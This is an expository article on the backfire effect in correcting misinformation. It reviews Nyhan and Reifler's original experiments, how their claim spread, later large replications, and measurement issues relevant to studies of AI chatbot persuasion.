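# The backfire effect and the measurement of AI persuasion risk

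## What a backfire effect is and how belief change is measured

The backfire effect is a supposed reaction to correction in which a person who believes something false reads evidence against it and then believes it more strongly. The idea became famous after 2010, when the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported the reaction in two of five experiments with mock news articles. Journalists soon treated it as a general law of how people respond to correction. Nyhan pointed out in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that the experiments did not support this reading.

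Experiments with AI chatbots now seem to show the reverse. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. Participants' belief fell by about 20%, and the drop was still there two months later. The journal *Science* has since put an expression of concern on the paper because the researchers found inconsistencies in their dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers' corrected analysis of 2,044 believers, from September 2026, still shows a drop of about 20%.

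These two results appear to conflict, and whether they do depends a good deal on which numbers the researchers compared. Nobody observes a belief directly, so in both cases researchers asked people for a number on a scale, compared it with another number, and treated the difference as a finding about belief.

### What counts as backfire

Here, a correction is any evidence or statement that a specific claim is false, whether it comes from a person, a text or a chatbot. It backfires when it leaves people believing the claim more than they would have without it. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) accept as a baseline either the same people's belief before the correction or the belief of a group that received no correction. The uncorrected group is the safer baseline because people's answers can change between two questionnaires for reasons unrelated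 to the correction.

A study with neither baseline can't show a backfire effect, so Swire-Thompson and colleagues exclude several often-cited studies. In one of them, from 2005, Skurnik and colleagues counted how often people misremembered false statements as true and true statements as false. More errors of the first kind may reveal something about memory, but they don't show whether those people would have believed the myths any less if nobody had corrected them.

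Suppose a rumour claims that a city's new bus lanes have doubled ambulance response times. One group reads the rumour and rates it from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), giving an average of 60. A second group reads the rumour and then the ambulance service's records, which show no slowdown, before rating it on the same scale. If the second group averages 64, the correction has backfired by 4 points. If it averages 60, the correction has failed but not backfired. Only a backfire gives a reason not to publish the records, because it means that they strengthened belief in the rumour.

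Now suppose the second group averages 55, while people who first see the rumour when asked to rate it average 40. The correction has worked, but the second group still believes the rumour more than people new to it do. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which people keep using a claim in their reasoning after a credible correction. Johnson and Seifert introduced the standard experiment in 1994. Their participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One group read that flammable materials had been carelessly stored in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that it was empty. When both groups answered questions about the fire, the first group referred to the flammable materials more often, although it remembered the story equally well. *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent,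 Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) reports the same pattern in 44 French speakers.

Continued influence and backfire therefore call for different comparison groups. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) showed 365 Americans the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Participants who read any of three kinds of correction blamed the flammable materials less often than participants who read none, so the corrections did not backfire on average. But corrections often leave people relying on a claim more than those who never saw it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* that this can happen even when people remember and accept the correction. Continued influence is well established for events such as fires, but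 *Did he or didn’t he?* describes the evidence as mixed for retracted allegations about a person.

A correction can also work at first and then wear off. The readers who averaged 55 on the day might average 59 a month later, with the uncorrected group still at 60. This is usually called belief regression, which is different from regression to the mean, a statistical artefact. Nyhan gives the real example of Barack Obama's long-form birth certificate. When Obama released it in April 2011, the share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose immediately, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level.

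Forgetting seems to explain part of the drift. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate headlines before a correction, immediately after it, and again a week or a month later. In the one-week experiment, belief in the false headlines rose again to the extent that participants no longer recognised that the headlines had been corrected. A researcher who looked only at the last two ratings would see belief rising after a correction and might well mistake this for backfire. The first rating helps prevent that mistake by providing the starting level for comparison. In an earlier one-month study that Wahlheim and colleagues summarise, belief in false statements moved back towards its starting level but did not rise above it.

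### Two proposed routes to backfire

Worldview backfire can occur when a correction contradicts part of a person's political or moral outlook and feels like an attack on their identity. Ecker and colleagues describe how the person may react with strong negative emotion, then defend the old view by discrediting the source, ignoring the evidence or dwelling on whatever supports that view. Someone who comes up with enough counter-arguments this way could end up more convinced than before. The theory predicts that belief will rise among drivers who campaigned against the bus lanes, but not among bus passengers. Reported cases are consistent with this pattern, since Swire-Thompson and colleagues found them almost exclusively in political or attitudinal subgroups and hardly ever in whole samples.

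According to the theory of familiarity backfire, repeating a myth to correct it can strengthen belief in it, even when the correction doesn't threaten anyone's identity. A writer who denies that apricot seeds cure cancer has to mention "apricot seeds" and "cure cancer" together, and each repetition makes the pairing easier to process. People tend to take that ease as a sign of truth. If they forget the denial but the claim still feels familiar, the correction could make them more likely to believe the myth. The theory therefore predicts backfire mainly after a delay, and in any audience, including people who first encounter the myth in the correction.

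Repeating a false claim without a correction does raise belief in it, a robust finding known as the illusory truth effect. For a familiarity backfire to occur, the boost from repetition has to outweigh the effect of the accompanying correction. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested this against the right baseline, a group that had not seen the claims at all. They found a backfire in a first experiment, then pre-registered a second, publicly fixing its hypotheses and analysis beforehand. The second experiment tested participants both immediately and after a week, and the backfire did not recur.

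Familiarity backfire and worldview backfire are easy to confuse. The idea of familiarity backfire goes back to an unpublished study in which people who saw a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine reported less favourable attitudes to vaccination than people who did not see it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues object that vaccination is also a worldview issue for many people, so the study's result can't be used to tell which mechanism, if either, produced it.

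### The basic experiment

Return to the bus lanes, with 1,000 readers of the rumour. A computer picks 500 of them at random to read the ambulance records and gives the other 500, the control group, an article of similar length about something else. Because chance alone decides who reads what, the groups differ at the outset only by luck, and a gap too large for luck must come from the correction. The average difference in outcome between the groups is the treatment effect. Suppose the average ratings are these:

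| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 63 | 55 | −8 |
| Control | 61 | 60 | −1 |

A researcher who asked for ratings only afterwards would compare 55 with the control group's 60 and report a fall of 5 points. A researcher who measured before and after but had no control group would report a fall of 8. A researcher with both the earlier ratings and a control group would subtract the control group's 1-point fall from the 8 and report a fall of 7.

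The after-only estimate is too small here because the correction group happened to start 2 points higher. The group could as easily have started lower, and in a small study such chance differences can be large enough to hide a successful correction or look like a backfire. Most backfire studies have nonetheless used the after-only design. Its advantages are that it needs only one session and avoids asking people about the myth beforehand. Asking repeats the myth, which complicates a test of familiarity backfire. Another concern about before-and-after designs is that people will remember their first answer and stick to it, but Swire-Thompson and colleagues see little sign of this, since the two designs yield effects of similar size.

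They recommend measuring both groups before and after. In 2020 they knew of only one backfire study that had done so, an experiment by Horne and colleagues on the vaccine attitudes of 315 adults. A later replication, *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, took an older design and added questions before the correction, so that it could compare participants with both a control group and their own earlier answers. Research on AI persuasion has adopted the stronger design. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had participants rate a policy before and after a conversation, and had the control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

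The measured effect also depends on what the control group reads. In a 2019 version of the warehouse experiment, which Laurent and colleagues discuss, the control group did not receive the false report but read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty. That group mentioned the paint and cylinders as often as the misinformed group did. The comparison therefore showed no continued influence, quite possibly because the control text had suggested the same idea.

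### Units and uncertainty

A 7-point fall on a 0–100 scale cannot be compared directly with a result from the 5-, 7- or 11-point scales that other researchers have used. To make results comparable, researchers commonly divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of people's answers around their average. If ratings of the bus-lane rumour have an SD of 25 points, a 7-point fall is 0.28 SD. The converted figure depends on who takes part. Among committed believers, whose ratings cluster near the top of the scale, the SD might be 14, which would make the same fall 0.5 SD. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that supplied facts and counter-arguments without an explicit aim of persuading lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, or 0.57 SD, which implies an SD of about 20 points.

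Hackenburg and colleagues use "percentage points" for points on a 0–100 scale. Elsewhere the phrase describes a change in the share of people who hold a view. For example, if 66% of the control group and 58% of the corrected group rate the rumour above 50, the gap is 8 percentage points. A fall of 20% is a proportion of the starting level, so a belief that starts at 80 falls by 16 points.

Any such figure is an estimate, because another 1,000 readers would have produced slightly different averages. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repetitions of the experiment. With an SD of 25, the interval around the after-only estimate runs from a fall of 8.1 points to a fall of 1.9. If people's first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the before-and-after comparison with a control group has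 a narrower interval, from a fall of 9 points to a fall of 5, because each person's first answer accounts for much of the variation between people.

By the usual convention, an estimate is statistically significant when this interval excludes zero. With 50 readers in each group instead of 500, the after-only interval would stretch from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 4.8. That range includes both a powerful correction and a modest backfire, so the result would not prove that the correction had no effect.

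The question people answer matters at least as much as the unit. Backfire researchers have measured belief in a claim, intentions such as getting vaccinated, and use of the claim in later reasoning, which do not change by the same amount. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) conclude that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller ones on attitudes and small ones on intentions. Corrections can also change a belief without changing the related attitude. For example, a driver may accept that bus lanes have not slowed ambulances and still want the lanes removed. An experiment on policy attitudes, like that of Hackenburg and colleagues, therefore does not measure quite the same thing as an experiment on a factual error.

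The risk from AI persuasion depends on how many people a persuasive chatbot reaches, how long the change lasts and whether anyone acts on it, so even a precise measurement of the right outcome is not enough to estimate it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, their AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but they detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The size of the effect also depends on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes to universal basic income by 0.36 SD, while eight weeks of arguments slipped into people's ordinary chats moved them by 0.034 SD.

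## The original experiments and how their claim grew

When Nyhan and Reifler began their experiments in 2005, political scientists had rarely tested whether news coverage can correct a false belief. In the few existing experiments, researchers told people the facts directly, then usually asked about their policy opinions rather than their factual beliefs. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) objected that people normally see corrections in news reports, next to the disputed claim and with less authority. So they wrote mock news articles, added a correction to some copies, and asked readers whether they believed the claim.

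The readers were undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest, who took part online for credit in psychology courses. Study 1 ran in autumn 2005 with 130 students and Study 2 in spring 2006 with 197. Students rated each claim only once, after reading, because Nyhan and Reifler thought people would stick to an earlier rating. They therefore measured the effect of a correction by comparing students who read it with students who read the same article without it.

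### The theory and the regression

The experiments tested worldview backfire. A conservative who believes Iraq had weapons of mass destruction may read that it had none, tell himself that the inspectors missed some or that Saddam Hussein moved them in time, and finish the article with more arguments for his belief than he started with. Nyhan and Reifler took this account of counter-arguing from the political psychologists Milton Lodge and Charles Taber.

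Nyhan and Reifler predicted that a correction's effect would depend on the reader's ideology, that it would fail among the people most inclined to believe the claim, and that "in some cases" it would raise their belief. They also accepted that enough clear evidence eventually persuades almost anyone. Their theory was therefore compatible with a correction working, doing nothing or backfiring among conservatives. Measuring counter-arguing might have helped to show whether the theory was right, but they did not measure it.

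Nyhan and Reifler's case for counter-arguing was indirect. They argued that conservatives who merely distrusted the press would have ignored the correction and answered like conservatives who never saw it, so distrust alone could not explain a rise in belief. The explanation also came fairly late. In a February 2008 draft with the same title, Nyhan and Reifler (2008) predicted a "backlash" because other researchers had reported similar reactions, but they did not yet give counter-arguing as the cause.

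To see whether the correction worked differently across the political spectrum, they fitted this regression:

Belief = b₀ + b₁ × Correction + b₂ × Ideology + b₃ × (Correction × Ideology) + b₄ × Knowledge

Belief is the student's agreement with the false claim, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Correction is 1 for students who read the correction and 0 for the rest. Ideology runs from −3 (very liberal) through 0 (centrist) to +3 (very conservative), and Knowledge is a score on five factual questions about politics. The correction changes a student's expected rating by b₁ + b₃ × Ideology. So b₁ is its effect on a centrist, and b₃, the interaction, is how much the effect changes with each step to the right. The correction backfires among conservatives if b₁ + b₃ × Ideology is positive at their end of the scale. Because the formula describes a straight line, it yields an estimate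 for every ideological category, even those with very few students.

### Study 1: weapons in Iraq

The article in Study 1 described a speech that President George W. Bush gave in Pennsylvania during the 2004 election campaign. It quoted his warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists, which could lead a reader to assume that Saddam had such weapons. The corrected version added a paragraph about the Duelfer Report, in which the CIA concluded that Iraq had neither stockpiles of banned weapons nor a programme to make them when the invasion began in March 2003. All the students then rated a single statement, which said that Iraq had an active weapons programme, the ability to produce the weapons and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them before US forces arrived.

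Across all 130 students, the correction made no significant difference, but its effect varied significantly with ideology (b₁ = 0.24, b₃ = 0.36). By these estimates, the correction lowered a very liberal student's rating by about 0.8 points and raised a conservative student's by almost 1 point. The increase was statistically significant for everyone to the right of centre.

Nyhan and Reifler gave the raw percentages in a footnote. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read only Bush's statement agreed with the item, compared with 64% of those who also read the correction. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. There were only 33 conservatives, so the percentages imply that either 7 of 11 or 9 of 14 conservatives who read the correction agreed.

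Kristin Sainani, a Stanford professor who co-hosts the statistics podcast Normal Curves, reran the analysis in 2025 with data from Nyhan's website and reproduced the published coefficients. She then looked at each ideological category separately and found that most of the rise came from students who called themselves simply "conservative". Their average rating was 2.8 without the correction and 4.2 with it, but each group had only five of them. All four "very conservative" students were, by chance, in the control group. The regression still implies that the correction would have raised their ratings by 1.3 points, although none of them read it.

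### Study 2: a reversal, a second backfire and a failed correction

In Study 2 the same students read articles on several topics, attributed to either the New York Times or FoxNews.com. Nyhan and Reifler varied the outlet to find out whether conservatives were reacting to a source they thought hostile. The outlet made no detectable difference, though they changed only the name at the top of the page.

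The new article about Iraqi weapons produced the opposite result. Conservatives who read the correction believed the claim less than those who did not. Nyhan and Reifler had moved the story from the campaign to a speech in December 2005, cut the correction to one sentence, and dropped the part of the survey item about hiding or destroying weapons. They acknowledged that these changes in context and wording could have mattered. They also suggested that conservatives cared less about the war by then, or had followed the Bush administration in defending it on other grounds. National polls gave this some support, since the share of Republicans who believed that Iraq had the weapons fell from 47% in October 2004 to 41% in March 2006. But too much had changed between the two experiments to tell which explanation was right.

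The second backfire came from an article on taxes, in which Bush said that his tax cuts had helped to increase government revenue. The correction showed that revenue had fallen from $2 trillion in 2000 to $1.8 trillion in 2003, and that in 2004 it was a smaller share of the economy than in any year since 1959. Among the 60 conservatives, 36% of those who did not read the correction agreed that the tax cuts had increased revenue, compared with 67% of those who read it. Among the other 136 students, 31% agreed without the correction and 28% with it.

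For their third topic, Nyhan and Reifler chose a claim they expected liberals to believe. The Democratic candidates John Kerry and John Edwards had spoken of a "ban" on stem cell research, but Bush had restricted only federal funding. The correction reduced belief in the ban among centrists and conservatives. It had almost no effect on liberals, so it failed among them but did not backfire.

The table shows how much the correction changed the five-point rating in each experiment, calculated from the published coefficients for students at −2 (liberal), 0 and +2 (conservative). A positive number means the correction increased belief in the false claim.

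| Experiment | Liberals | Centrists | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi weapons, 2005 | −0.48 | +0.24 | +0.96 |
| Iraqi weapons, 2006 | +0.36 | −0.16 | −0.67 |
| Tax cuts, 2006 | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Stem cells, 2006 | −0.06 | −0.40 | −0.73 |

The +0.36 for liberals in the second weapons experiment is probably a by-product of fitting a straight line rather than a real backfire. In their draft, Nyhan and Reifler called a similar estimate an anomaly, because all four very liberal students who read the correction strongly disagreed that Iraq had the weapons. When they compared the raw ratings of left-of-centre students for the published version, they found no significant difference. The two conservative backfires have better support, because the raw percentages moved in the same direction as the regression estimates.

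### The footnotes and the eight conservatives

Study 1 also had a third group, which read a different correction and is mentioned only in the footnotes. Nyhan and Reifler left this group out "for ease of exposition". In the draft, they called its correction "causal" and based it on Johnson and Seifert's research with the warehouse-fire story. They wrote that excluding the group did not substantively affect the main results, but they did not publish its ratings.

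Study 2 also covered a fourth topic, Michael Moore's claim in *Fahrenheit 9/11* that the United States fought in Afghanistan so that the oil company Unocal could build a gas pipeline there. Nyhan and Reifler tested a correction of this claim, found no significant results relevant to their argument, and offered the results on request. The abstract therefore describes four experiments, although they ran five. The fifth is disclosed in a footnote, so a reader who skips the footnotes will count two backfires in four experiments instead of two in five.

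The most fragile result comes from an analysis that Nyhan and Reifler added after seeing that the 2006 weapons correction had worked. They wondered whether the most committed conservatives had still resisted it, so they looked at the 34 students who named Iraq as the country's most important problem. Only eight of them were right of centre, and Sainani found that four had read the correction and four had not. Nyhan and Reifler warned that the analysis "pushes the data to the limit".

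In the 2008 draft, Nyhan and Reifler described the result as "another backfire effect". By 2010 they had changed this to "null". The estimate was still in the direction of backfire, with a rise of about 1.1 points for a conservative, but it narrowly missed even the lenient 10% significance threshold. With eight people, the result is consistent with almost any answer, including a large backfire and none at all. Swire-Thompson and colleagues nonetheless wrote in their 2020 review that Nyhan and Reifler "did find the phenomenon" in this subset, which matches the draft better than the published article.

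The change may also explain why the abstract mentions "several instances" of backfire when the results contain two. Nyhan and Reifler used the same phrase in the draft's abstract, when they counted three. They seem to have downgraded the third result and left the phrase unchanged.

### How the claim spread

The findings reached the public well before the article appeared in March 2010. Pocket's *lol something matters*, a reprint of a Slate essay by Daniel Engber, traces the coverage to Shankar Vedantam, a science writer at the Washington Post. In September 2007, Vedantam reported on the unpublished study of the flu-vaccine flyer, and a week later, on WNYC radio, he described the first weapons experiment. Several hundred outlets around the world eventually covered Nyhan and Reifler's work.

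Vedantam wrote about the research in the Post in September 2008, and Nyhan quoted part of the article in a blog post, *Corrections research in Washington Post*. The quoted passage correctly attributes the backfire to conservatives and notes that the stem cell correction did not have the same effect on liberals. But it mentions only the weapons experiment in which the correction backfired and omits the one that reversed the result. It also describes the tax correction as a refutation by prominent economists, although the students had read a paragraph of revenue figures.

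Reifler was already drawing practical advice from the results, telling the Post that corrections sent to "committed Republicans" about Sarah Palin's record would not be effective and might strengthen their belief in her claims. The journalist Jonathan Chait went further in the New Republic, writing that if the finding was broadly correct, fact-checking John McCain would only rally Republicans to his side. Both men were applying evidence from a few dozen students at one university to the voters of a national party.

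Nyhan, too, sometimes went beyond the data. In an early interview, rebroadcast in On the Media's *Walking Back the Backfire Effect* (2017), he said that people had been "so successful at bringing to mind reasons the correction was wrong" that they ended up more convinced. He was describing the counter-arguing theory as though he and Reifler had observed it. Some passages in the article itself also invite a broad reading, including the warning in its final paragraph that attempts to correct mistaken beliefs "may only make matters worse".

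As the finding spread, accounts of it tended to drop its limits. ABC News, in a summary that Nyhan later singled out, said that when facts contradict our beliefs, they "are either ignored or twisted to support our positions". The summary mentioned neither that the result applied to conservatives nor that it occurred only sometimes. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute's site, quoted the result for conservatives correctly, then concluded that fact-checking had "reinforced the mistaken belief". The notes to a podcast episode of Adam Ruins Everything define the backfire effect as a rule that pressing people harder makes them less likely to change their minds. This definition covers everyone and doesn't require their belief to grow stronger.

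Academic accounts also varied. *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017) carefully describes the 2005 weapons experiment, specifying that the backfire occurred on the right of the scale, but then adds that researchers have documented the effect "many times". In the same year, *Processing political misinformation* reported that the 2006 experiment had not repeated the result. Even critics can get details wrong. Normal Curves calls the second weapons experiment an exact repeat of the first, although it used a new article and item.

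Citations helped spread the claim. The political scientist Tom Wood, who later ran a large replication, told Engber that researchers had cited the article four times as often as any other of similar age in the same journal. By 2025 the article had more than 4,000 citations.

### Advice to fact-checkers

In 2011 the psychologists John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky published *The Debunking Handbook*, an eight-page guide to correcting misinformation that was also available in 11 other languages. It presented backfire as a real danger, drawing on both the political experiments and the flyer study. Lewandowsky stated the effect without qualification in a 2014 interview with Vox, saying, "If you tell people one thing, they'll believe the opposite."

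The flyer study provided weak support for such advice. Sainani found a draft of it in an internet archive. On average, students who had read the flyer rated the importance of flu vaccination at 3 out of 9, and students who had read nothing rated it at 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups' intentions to get vaccinated were almost identical, at 3.2 and 3.1. A later version may have contained different results, but this draft does not show the backfire that Norbert Schwarz, one of the researchers, described in a published summary.

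Schwarz told Engber that he had advised Barack Obama's presidential campaign never to say that Obama was not a Muslim, because repeating the rumour would cause a backlash, and to stress his Christian faith instead. At the end of 2017 Facebook stopped putting red warning boxes on false links, a decision the Pocket essay links to the same fear of a backlash. *Does the “backfire effect” exist—and does it matter for factcheckers?*, published in 2019 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes how people often took the effect to mean that fact-checks were useless or counterproductive.

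In his 2021 review, Nyhan rejected two common readings of his work: that all corrections are counterproductive, and that backfire is the main reason false beliefs last. Three of the five experiments produced no backfire, which contradicts the first reading. The second would not follow even if the two that did produce one were entirely sound, because people can react against a correction only if they see it, and most never do. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Nyhan thinks false beliefs survive mainly because corrections don't reach the people who need them or their effects wear off, while politicians and sympathetic media keep repeating the claims. Twelve years after the invasion of Iraq, 42% of Americans and 51% of Republicans still told pollsters that US troops had found weapons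 of mass destruction there.

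## The large replications and what remains of the effect

By the time Nyhan published his review, other researchers had tried to produce backfire in experiments with thousands of participants and had almost always failed. Two of them, the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, were graduate students when the 2010 article appeared, and they began their own experiments expecting to extend its findings. They told Poynter they had hoped to learn which issues produced backfire among liberals and which among conservatives.

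### Fifty-two corrections

In 2019, Wood and Porter published five experiments that tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and through Lucid, a survey panel whose members resemble the American public more closely. Participants read misleading statements by politicians from both parties, were randomly assigned to read a correction or not, and then rated the false claim on a five-point scale. Flynn and Li note in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, a summary for the Institute for Public Relations, that the corrections came from neutral government sources, and that some claims stood alone while others appeared in longer news articles. Wood and Porter modelled their regression on Nyhan and Reifler's. They also reused the Iraqi weapons article and wrote a new one in which Donald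 Trump promised that his tax cuts would increase federal revenue, much as Bush had claimed in the 2006 experiment.

Wood and Porter chose conditions that ought to favour backfire, running experiments during the 2016 presidential primaries and picking the most controversial politicians and statements they could find. They sometimes corrected what a politician had implied rather than what he or she had said. For example, Hillary Clinton had spoken of an "epidemic of gun violence", and they told participants that gun violence had roughly halved in 20 years. Critics complained that Clinton had never claimed it was rising. Wood replied that he and Porter had tested literal corrections separately and found no difference.

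According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly reduced belief on 85% of the 52 issues among liberals (44 issues), 96% among moderates (50) and 83% among conservatives (43). No group backfired on any issue. If corrections had no effect, chance should have produced about four statistically significant backfires across the 156 combinations of group and issue. An earlier draft of the study, covering 36 issues, did report one backfire, on Iraqi weapons, but it disappeared when Wood and Porter simplified the survey item.

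The corrections did not bring liberals and conservatives into agreement. In the draft, the most conservative participants' rating of a claim about crime by immigrants fell only to the midpoint of the scale, from roughly 3.5 to 3. People also accepted a correction more readily when it contradicted the other side. Wood and Porter found that corrected and uncorrected participants gave the same answers about policy, so someone could learn that gun violence had fallen and still want the same gun laws.

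Porter and Wood later extended the work to 63 issues. Corrections improved accuracy on more than 96% of them and backfired on none. But most of this evidence comes from people who rated a claim shortly after reading the correction, so it provides little information about what they believed a week later.

### Policy arguments and vaccines

Committed people may find it harder to dispute a government statistic than evidence about whether a policy works. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2018) therefore looked for backlash against evidence and arguments. They asked for people's opinions in a first survey and ran the experiment in a second, so they knew who supported and who opposed a policy before anyone saw the evidence.

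Their first experiment, on gun control, had a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. It began about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016, when feelings about the subject were strong. Participants saw either no graphs or graphs from a fictitious academic article with evidence for or against gun control. The graphs against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who had supported such laws, whereas a backfire effect would have increased their support. Opinions on specific gun policies hardly changed in any group.

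In the second experiment, 1,170 people watched two short videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of an increase who watched two videos against it named a minimum wage about $1.70 lower than supporters who watched one video from each side. Opponents who watched two videos in favour named one about 60 cents higher, although that estimate is less certain.

The third experiment revisited a classic 1979 study in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Supporters and opponents both reported becoming more extreme. But all the students read the same mixture, so the study had no comparison group that read different evidence. Guess and Coppock gave 683 people one of six combinations of favourable, unfavourable and inconclusive reports. Participants who read two favourable reports rated their belief in deterrence about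 one point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read two unfavourable ones. The difference was nearly identical for supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

Guess and Coppock (2020) estimated 24 effects for supporters and opponents, and 23 were in the direction of the evidence. The exception was a tiny increase, well within the margin of error, in supporters' preference for gun regulation after they saw graphs against it. In an appendix, they report one hint of backlash, significant only at the lenient 10% level. It appeared among people who said gun control mattered little to them, although the worldview theory predicts it among people who care a great deal.

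An average can still hide a minority who move in the wrong direction. If 80% of readers lower their rating by 10 points and 20% raise theirs by 5, the average falls by 7 and the correction looks like a success. Guess and Coppock checked for this by comparing the spread of answers in each group, because evidence that pushes people in opposite directions should increase the spread. They saw no such pattern for gun control or the death penalty. For the minimum wage, one group that watched a video from each side had more varied opinions than a group that watched neutral videos. That could mean some people backlashed, or only that some were persuaded more than others. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that experiments like theirs can demonstrate backlash but can't prove that it never happens.

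Backfire seemed more likely to turn up in studies of vaccination. Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues reported in 2014 that correcting a vaccine myth made people who were already averse to vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and Nyhan and Reifler reported a similar result for the flu vaccine in 2015. People's intention to vaccinate fell, rather than their belief in the myth growing stronger, but a public health agency would still have good reason to worry. Haglin's replication, *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017), did not reproduce the flu result. It is one of more than a dozen studies in The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) that looked for backfire and did not find it.

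### Two election campaigns

After finishing their experiments, Wood and Porter showed their draft to Nyhan and Reifler. The draft got a place on a panel Nyhan was chairing at the American Political Science Association's annual meeting. He also gave them notes and recommended the draft to his 19,000 Twitter followers, which brought it much of its early publicity.

The four then looked for backfire together at the height of the 2016 campaign. They chose Trump's portrayal of a country overrun by crime, which his campaign manager had defended during the Republican convention by disparaging FBI statistics. In the study, later published as *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019), participants read a news article about Trump's convention speech, and some copies included FBI figures showing a long fall in crime. In early results that Nyhan published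 in the New York Times during the campaign, 77% of Trump supporters who read the article without the figures believed that crime had risen over the previous ten years, compared with 45% of those who read it with them. Among Clinton supporters, the shares were 43% and 32%.

Trump's supporters therefore changed their beliefs more than his opponents did, though their beliefs were also less accurate to begin with. They did not think any less of Trump. Nyhan mentions that people in such studies also protected their loyalties by accepting a fact and then questioning the credibility of the information. An essay by the researchers, reprinted by Hot Air (2020), describes a similar test on the night of Trump's first debate with Clinton. Trump supporters who saw a correction of one of his statements were half a point more accurate, on a five-point scale, than those who did not.

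*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports the most demanding test, eight experiments with 17,681 people during the last two months of the 2020 campaign. Porter and Wood were on the team. The researchers took 21 widely circulating false claims, on average 13 days after each first appeared online, and showed them in their original form as tweets, Facebook posts, videos or fake news articles. The corrections were real articles from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. For each claim, participants saw nothing, the claim alone, or the claim followed by the correction. They then said whether the claim was accurate and how sure they were, and the researchers combined the two answers into a score from 0 to 100.

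Seeing a false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points. Adding the correction lowered belief by 10.5 points, so people who saw both ended up about 6 points below people who had seen neither. The researchers tested some claims more than once, making 24 comparisons in all. Corrections significantly reduced belief in 20 of them and increased it in none.

Two further results count against the counter-arguing theory. Democrats responded more strongly than Republicans to corrections of claims that suited their own party, although the theory predicts that people will resist those corrections. The researchers suggest that Republicans may have met the false claims more often beforehand, or trusted PolitiFact less. Corrections also worked better on people who enjoy thinking hard and do well on tests of careful reasoning. These people should be the best at inventing counter-arguments, but they seem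 to have spent longer reading the correction instead.

The researchers contacted participants again to see how much of the effect had lasted. At the end of the first session, they had shown the corrections to everyone who had seen a false claim, because they thought it unethical to leave people misinformed. They therefore could not track the effect of a false claim alone, so they compared people who had seen both the claim and the correction during the experiment with people who had seen neither. After a week, 66% of the initial difference remained. For the six claims they followed for more than two weeks, half remained.

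### Denials of things nobody has heard

These experiments mostly concern worldview backfire. Familiarity backfire had different defenders, including Norbert Schwarz, who had helped publicise the flu-vaccine flyer study. He and Madeline Jalbert continued to warn of the danger, which should be greatest when people first hear the myth from the correction.

In 2021 the psychologists Autry and Duarte reported a backfire of this kind. They argued that earlier tests had missed it because those tests corrected stereotypes or claims that readers could easily have expected. An unexpected denial takes more mental work. A reader who learns that a car "was not blue", when nobody has said it was, has to imagine a blue car to make sense of the sentence, and may later remember the colour without the "not". In their first experiment, which used a single story, readers of such denials relied more on the false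 detail than readers who had seen no mention of it. In a second experiment with a wider range of stories, the difference was not statistically significant.

Another possible explanation for the first result is that people expect writers to mention only what is relevant, so a pointless denial suggests that somebody had a reason to believe the thing denied. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) tried to make the denials relevant by having each one concern the cause of an event. One story reported that FC Tokyo had left out its star winger, Yasuto Tanaka, and that the chairman had said this was not because of a failed drug test. Other readers got the same story without any mention of drugs.

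In the first experiment, 276 people answered open questions about such stories, and the denials did not significantly increase references to the denied cause. In the second, 604 people rated possible explanations immediately or a week later. Immediately after reading, people who had seen a denial were less inclined to accept the explanation it rejected than people who had never come across that explanation. After a week this benefit had gone, but the denials had not backfired. The data were about 12 times more likely if the denial had no effect than if it had one.

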